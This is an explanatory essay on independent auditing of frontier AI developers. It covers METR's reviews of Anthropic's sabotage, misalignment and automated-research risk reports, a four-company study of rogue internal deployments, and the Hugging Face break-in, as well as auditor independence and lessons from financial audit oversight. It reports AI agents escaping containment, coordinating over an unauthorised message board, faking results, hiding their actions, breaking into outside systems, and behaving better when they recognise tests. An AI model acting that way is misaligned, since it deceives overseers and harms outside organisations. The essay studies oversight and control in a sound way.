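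Auditors have secrets to protect as well. If a company sees the test questions, it can train its models on them, and if it knows when the practice alarms will come, it can put its best people on duty. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that can process data without revealing it to the chip's owner. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a way to protect both sides' information using enclaves on Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that the tests involved only small systems outside normal use.

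Better records can also create a privacy problem, because logs of agents' work may contain personal data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends tamper-evident storage only for the records that an audit's conclusions depend on.

Deciding what the public should learn is harder. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to trusted outsiders. It adds that a promise of confidentiality can make companies more open because they worry less about their reputations. But if bad findings are kept from the public, good findings give it no assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators, and having the company publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

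Charnock and colleagues go further in their paper on embedded assessments, proposing that evaluators publish detailed reports themselves at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive passages, but the evaluators would say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. This seems better for outsiders, who would know when something important was missing. A report could reveal that an agent escaped twice and that staff took five hours to respond, without describing the flaw the agent exploited.

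### How long a finding stays valid

An audit can take months, and by the time the report comes out, the company may be using different models with different tools. If findings about containment stayed reliable for six weeks, an annual audit like the one in Illinois would leave the public without a current finding for 46 weeks of the year.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking some things more often than others. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, since these change slowly. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would also prompt a review. Automated monitoring would track whatever changes from day to day, such as the settings of a running system. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse or go back for review when those conditions changed. Aviation has a similar rule. A company that changes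 so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate.

The auditor's finding that the company's agents were under control in the first quarter of 2027 would still be true in April, but it would not be enough to show that they remained under control. That conclusion might also depend on the company keeping the same network barriers and monitoring software and giving its agents no new tools. An escape or a change to the barriers would trigger a review. In the meantime, an automated system could attempt a forbidden connection every day and send the result to the auditor and the company at the same time.

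It is hard to decide which changes to a company's systems should cancel an audit finding. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. If every update cancelled a finding, a company that updated its systems daily would never have a valid one, and people would soon ignore the cancellations. If only major updates did, the company would be tempted to call most of its updates minor. Switching to a more capable model should probably cancel a finding even when the company has changed nothing else, because barriers that held a weaker agent may not hold a stronger one.

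Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators who work inside the company continuously and can check whether a repair lasts. They regard periodic visits, with extra reviews after serious incidents, as a stopgap. Continuous evaluation takes more of everyone's time, and automated monitoring catches only the problems that somebody thought to measure. Their paper also lists unannounced inspections as an option. These could find some of the problems that monitoring misses, because the company would have no time to prepare.

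## What outside reviews of AI developers have found so far

Outside reviewers with access to private material have corrected mistakes in developers' reasoning and found facts the public could not have known. But nobody appears to have published anything like a full audit of a frontier developer. METR did most of the work published so far, often by checking whether the evidence supported a company's written argument that its models posed little risk. The companies decided what METR could see and, to varying degrees, what it could publish.

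### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that its models would, on their own, take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from the models then in use was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released METR's review of the argument alongside the report.

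METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. A small METR team began the review on August 20 and took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave the team the unredacted report, samples of data from its alignment tests and a draft of its own internal review. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.

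The checklist led to the most useful correction. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to act on them without writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider reading only the published report would probably have missed this.

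An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. The published review listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Claude Opus 4 could pursue bad aims almost instinctively, without writing anything suspicious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

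METR could do little to check Anthropic's answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown from one of its models to the next.

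In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but found several parts of the argument weak. Its main worry was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic showed METR five passages redacted from the public copy, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR published one review of the report it first received and another of a revised version, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

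METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered in August that an early version of the same model had broken into another organisation's computers in January. This happened during a security test that the model had been told was a simulation, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But the delay in discovering it shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if the company isn't good at noticing them. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents.

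### The review of automated research

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions offered too few gradations, and that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, long before it could do all of the research itself.

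METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would have missed the more useful criticism, that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish the conclusion.

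Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared a draft of its internal review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that there were no specific redactions to comment on, but that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, which readers could not check.

### The October review of misalignment

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. It covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, as outlined in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

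Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment.

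Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The risk could therefore rise as models become more capable.

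Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Without their review, the public would have had a more favorable picture.

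For this review, the researchers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. They had none of the access that METR's embedded team later received. They could find gaps in Anthropic's argument but could not establish how well the monitoring worked, which an auditor might do by setting off practice alarms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor wording and points of method.

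In all four of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the reasoning behind it. A sceptic might suspect that METR is reluctant to tell a company that its models are dangerous. A more charitable explanation is that the models posed little risk of catastrophe and METR had other evidence for this, including its own tests. The published reviews don't show which explanation is right, though METR did say that Anthropic had failed to prove its case, which a reviewer anxious to please would probably have avoided.

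### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

The largest review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came out in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, and gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI.

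METR approached the question by asking whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. To measure their abilities, it set them eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and trying to hide what they had done.

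METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face break-in that summer, when agents went unnoticed for weeks, made the warning look well founded. None of the four companies could have produced this assessment alone, because none had inside access to the other three.

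None of the four companies could veto the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the removed material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

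METR was unusually open about how its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had affected the project's design and some of its judgements. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably helped bring four rivals into one project, but an insurer or a customer choosing between them would have wanted those comparisons.

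### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Readers can compare OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in with the outside researchers' analysis, a rare chance to see what a company and its reviewers each disclosed about the same event.

The outside reviewers revealed much more about the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report had mostly confirmed what people already knew, while METR's findings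 were worse than he had imagined.

OpenAI disclosed that its staff had noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that an agent was communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The company admitted that some early signs should have prompted a faster response, according to Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI sobre invasão* (2026). Consultants including the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's report. The outside researchers could not ask who had seen the May warnings or why nobody had understood them, because they were restricted to one week in July.

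OpenAI promised better isolation of its tests, stricter limits on network access and more monitoring (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). These measures address the technical failure. thezvi complained that OpenAI had shown little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture, and the outside investigation of the agents could not make up for that.

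Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI that helped analyse the logs was so unreliable because it was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's most detailed look inside a company so far concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied private data on training and computing power, examined test results for unreleased models and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

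A narrower estimate, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, was that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, about seven of the nine extra points would be due to the use of AI under METR's estimate.

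Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Their average estimate in informal polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

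The private data raised the estimate only modestly compared with the uncertainty. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. But thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models could also fit a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace, and that the unreleased ones make this hard to believe. He added that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, access to the private data changed the minds of people who had followed the subject closely for years.

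The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving faster than on other work, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. But the pace could increase further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence that a major bottleneck would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reported that METR had changed its view on this several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in it.

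Faster progress makes the October review more worrying. If risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reason will stop applying as they improve. A conclusion that would have stayed valid for a year at the old pace would last a little over six months at 1.9 times that pace.

On the same day, METR published a shorter review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading of the evidence and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to ETV Bharat,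 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy. An outside opinion is especially valuable here because a company judging whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't.

### The inquiry into four Anthropic incidents

Preparing for a review can also reveal new facts. Anthropic had found the three incidents it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident, the January one involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

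METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, in an inquiry separate from the study of acceleration. The inquiry was to last eight weeks initially and could be extended, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to both organisations. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so the public has only Anthropic's account of why its models behaved as they did.

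### Reviews by governments and other organisations

Government evaluators have found serious problems too, mostly by testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during a test of its hacking skills. This happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests.

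The nine runs don't measure how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, but they show that evaluators can contribute to accidents as well as discover them. Auditors who run dangerous tests therefore need containment as good as they demand of developers. The institute published an incident report even though its own test had caused the problem. Anthropic's analysis of what had gone wrong appeared in October alongside an independent report.

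The same institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release and within hours found universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI said that it had dealt with them before launch. METR also tested the model and found that it cheated more than other public models.

METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and advised the company on the risks of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In a later trial inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood found flaws in how the company monitored its agents.

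Other organisations have graded the companies against one another. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and the nonprofit SaferAI gave it 35 out of 100, the highest marks either awarded, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Both rated how well companies had identified and prepared for catastrophic risks. The public can use these grades more easily than a long METR review, but a high grade for planning doesn't show that a company follows its plan.

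### What readers can verify

The companies' rights over publication have varied, and so has the amount they removed.

| METR's review | What METR saw | The company's rights over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Private report, some test data, answers to questions | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, private data on their use and monitoring | Approval of any private information, but no veto | Some supporting details |
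| Misalignment, October 2026 | Private risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Training data, results for unreleased models, interviews | Redaction of private information | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic did not use its right of veto in October, but it used a narrower right heavily in November. This is probably because METR's October reviewers had only one document, while its November team knew what was making Anthropic's research faster. A review without redactions may mean only that the company showed the reviewers little that it wanted to keep secret.

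ETV Bharat quoted McCandlish as giving two reasons for the November redactions: the material was commercially sensitive, and publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material safety alone would justify withholding. According to thezvi, the redacted passages included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check one of the most important claims about what happens next.

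Anthropic could not suppress METR's overall conclusions about risk, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table showing which of the main evidence it could discuss, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team.

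When experts who have seen the evidence disagree about it, a second opinion is useful. Anthropic could get one without publishing secrets by showing the same material to another evaluator and letting it report separately.

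## Who could do the audits, and what would keep them independent

According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR has written most of the published reviews of frontier developers but has only about 35 employees. If every frontier developer had to let in an auditor, other organisations would have to do most of the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest specialist AI testers, accounting and law firms, security firms and government bodies. Musk proposes that the developers test one another. The people who understand frontier models tend to have close ties to the companies that build them, while the firms with plenty of trained auditors tend to know much less about the models.

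### The candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Capacity | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio | Strong on testing models, less experienced with whole companies | Small | By invitation | No shareholders, but they need donors and continued access |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Strong on records and controls, weaker on frontier models | Large | By contract; used to confidential files | They want to keep the client and perhaps sell it other services |
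| Security and product-testing firms | Strong on break-ins and test procedures, weaker on misalignment | Large in security, small in AI | By contract | The client usually pays |
| Government institutes | Strong in some countries | Limited by budgets and salaries | A law could compel it | No need for fees, but exposed to politics |
| Rival laboratories | Strongest on models | Large, but busy with their own products | Probably only to finished models | They may gain from a competitor's trouble, or from going easy on each other |

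One audit could draw on several of these. To check a claim that a company keeps its AI agents under control, an accounting firm could examine the lists of permitted systems and the incident files, a security firm could attack the network barriers, and METR could test how hard the agents try to get out. Brundage and colleagues propose making a lead auditor responsible for the whole result. Otherwise, each firm might assume that another had checked a safeguard such as the alarm. Anthropic already uses several kinds of evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture, each with its own task, but nobody is responsible for combining their conclusions.

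Government institutes could avoid many of the commercial conflicts, but Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. The second reason has become more persuasive since the Trump administration's feud with Anthropic, because even an accurate official audit might look like part of the feud if it were unfavourable to the company. But with so few frontier developers to examine, a well-paid government team of a hundred people might be enough.

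Musk's proposal could start at once, and he thinks China might agree to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when they assessed each other's systems. According to ANI, Musk compared the idea to the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. But a mistaken safety test could hurt people who have never used the model, a greater harm than a mistaken film rating would do. Gyges observes that the industries best known for regulating themselves sell entertainment, where government control would raise questions of free speech.

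Rivals would also see too little to audit each other well. OpenAI is very unlikely to show Anthropic its network records or board minutes, and competition law might not allow it. Rivals could still give an auditor useful evidence by running tests that the audited company hasn't seen and can't have trained its model to pass.

### Payment, access and jobs

An auditor that relies on a client's fees has a reason not to upset that client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. A firm that audited only frontier developers would struggle to stay below that, since even with five clients paying equal fees, each would provide 20% of its income. The firm could reduce each client's share by taking on other work, but this favours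 large accounting firms over specialists.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose the auditors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors, before the industry grew too used to that arrangement. The contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have announced this autumn do not change who chooses the evaluators.

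An evaluator that refuses payment from a company still depends on it for access. If it loses access to a leading developer, it loses material for its research and much of its appeal to donors, so it may soften a report to keep that access. A law could take the decision about access away from the company. Without such a law, a contract could guarantee access for several years and require the company to explain publicly why it ended the arrangement early.

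Auditors' past and future jobs create a subtler conflict of interest. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers or might like to. Former employees may also hold shares they can't easily sell while the company remains private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Because experts are so scarce, they would still let a recent employee work on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

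Existing rules may be too loose. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who used to work for the auditee and gave his shares to his sister, who offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. Disclosure would at least warn readers. A ban on joining the auditee for a year or two would do more to remove the temptation, but it would also put some good people off auditing.

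A company can also look for a lenient auditor, who may be honest but still miss a great deal because of a narrow method or a tight deadline. Standard contracts would help by preventing audit firms from competing to ask for the least access. Brundage and colleagues also point to evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor must personally sign the findings.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

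METR has gone further than most auditors to avoid depending on the developers it audits for money. It relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR had recently announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it doesn't seem to need the developers' money.

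The companies do give METR access to their models and significant numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are as much a payment as cash. That criticism is unfair when METR uses the tokens to test the donor's own model, since any auditor needs access from the company it audits. Tokens for METR's general research are closer to a gift. METR could publish their value each year, or buy them at the normal price now that it has the money.

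The personal ties are harder to deal with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and OpenAI colleague, according to a New York Post report retold by The Blaze. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic.

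Critics also trace METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. Much of this argument concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Its main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges notes that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR from the start.

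A more dramatic version of the charge, from the blogger Kevin Bass, spread widely in September. He claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares were in effect paying for METR's favourable reviews, and Protos reported this without checking it. Moskovitz replied that a foundation owned all the shares and that he did not benefit from them personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Even if some of the money reached METR this way, a donor several steps away has much less influence over a report than the company that decides whether to give METR access.

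METR replies, in part, that it can't do the work without people like these. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has written as elizabethbarnes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. A team with no friends at any AI company would be easier to trust, but it might not have thought to ask how Anthropic's training affected its models' written reasoning. That question led Anthropic to correct its 2025 sabotage report.

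METR has also criticised Anthropic. It called the company's evidence on misalignment far from adequate. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by Scripps News. This is reasonable evidence that METR isn't simply protecting its friends, although investors may not worry about news that a company's research is speeding up.

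Shared beliefs may threaten an auditor's independence more than friendship or money. Many people at METR and Anthropic came to AI through the same concern about losing control of very capable systems, so they may agree too quickly about which dangers deserve attention. METR would quite likely notice an agent plotting to escape, but another evaluator might be better at noticing that a chatbot was making lonely teenagers more dependent on it.

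METR's own policy includes a good test, in which staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test and suggests picturing oil companies assessed by an evaluator whose funding comes from charities with oil money. Many reasonable people would probably trust a favourable METR report on Anthropic somewhat less after learning about the ties between the two, but they would have little reason to discount a critical one. A second evaluator from a different background would therefore be most useful when METR concludes that Anthropic's risks are low, as it has so far.

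### Whether six people are enough

Even a fully independent METR team could be too small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that six auditors with the same access as employees would also have as much to read as employees do, and would have to keep up with it while designing their own tests. He has seen security audits in which two people found real problems in the areas they had time to check, and everyone treated the unchecked areas as if they had passed.

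Anthropic's search for incidents this summer supports his point. It covered about 481 million test records. Six people each reading one record a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 670 years to read them all. Auditors will have to rely on software, often including AI, to choose which records they read, and they may have to rely on Anthropic to tell them which records exist.

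But six people can check a few important claims well. Within a few months, they could run 20 practice alarms, trace a sample of incidents from the logs to the files and interview 50 employees. Three METR researchers produced the October review that found serious gaps in Anthropic's argument. A small team's report can list what the team didn't examine, so that readers don't assume those areas are fine.

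Krell would still rather have the six-person team than none, and he called the arrangement a pilot. He will judge it by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. Staffing such teams across the industry could be difficult. If a thorough audit took 30 people, auditing five frontier developers would take 150, more than four times METR's entire staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

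METR used to be careful not to exaggerate its role. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with developers as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements for evaluating new models. It now has better access but, as Gyges points out, still has no authority over Anthropic.

### Why people rely on financial auditors

Huang's comparison with financial auditors leaves out the rules and institutions that let accountants get so far by asking the right questions.

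Accountants share detailed rules. If a company sells a three-year software subscription for $300, the rules determine how much of that counts as income this year. Two competent auditors should reach nearly the same answer, and they can check what a manager tells them against the rules. Someone auditing an AI developer can ask how quickly staff respond to an escaped agent, but no accepted rule determines whether an hour is fast enough.

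Careless accountants can also lose a great deal of money, because investors who relied on a bad audit may sue. Liability would be harder to apply to AI auditors, because an auditor may be tiny compared with the developer and one missed flaw could contribute to billions of dollars of damage. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, or fear being sued by a developer whose share price fell after an honest report. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for the same harm.

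Shared rules and the threat of lawsuits did not prevent the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. It publishes what it finds and can punish the firms.

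PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits. They examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found that 23% were seriously deficient, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*) and 46% in 2023 (PCAOB figures). The 2025 rate was 8% for the four largest US firms and 32% for the smaller US firms outside the big international networks. Canada's audit overseer, CPAB (2026), reported significant findings in 23% of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025.

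A deficient audit here is one in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been right, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, American accountants have had about ninety years of compulsory audits to learn from. People auditing frontier developers for the first time will probably do worse, and at present nobody would inspect their work.

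### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB for AI. It would write standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those whose work was poor. An inspector could give a second team the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusions. The PCAOB can examine only a sample of audits, but because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the AI body might be able to repeat part of every audit.

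The PCAOB also offers a way to pay for this. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, of which $306 million comes from a levy on public companies and brokers, according to the SEC (2026), the securities regulator that supervises it. No company can reduce its share by complaining about an inspection. A levy of $10 million a year on each of five AI developers would raise $50 million, more than three times CAISI's budget. The levy could also pay the auditors if it were large enough.

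But a levy doesn't protect an overseer from the government. President Trump's SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its staff and budget, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The board brought far fewer disciplinary cases in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), though most of those cases came before its chair was removed in July.

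This casts some doubt on the improvement in the figures. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calculated that if the big four firms had kept improving at their recent pace, their rate would have fallen from 20% to between 14% and 17%. It fell to 8%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, a drop that had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of happening at random. The firms may have improved, or the board may have removed findings that its inspectors had proposed. The article calls its suspicions speculative, because the law keeps the process secret. An AI overseer could avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing its inspectors' draft findings and any changes to them, with trade secrets removed.

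Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove the overseer's board members, and would reserve many seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for one president to take over the board, but also harder to persuade Congress to give the board any power over American companies.

### Compulsory audits in New York City and the EU

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers may use such a tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

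These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or carry great weight in the decision, and the employer decides whether its tool meets that test. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

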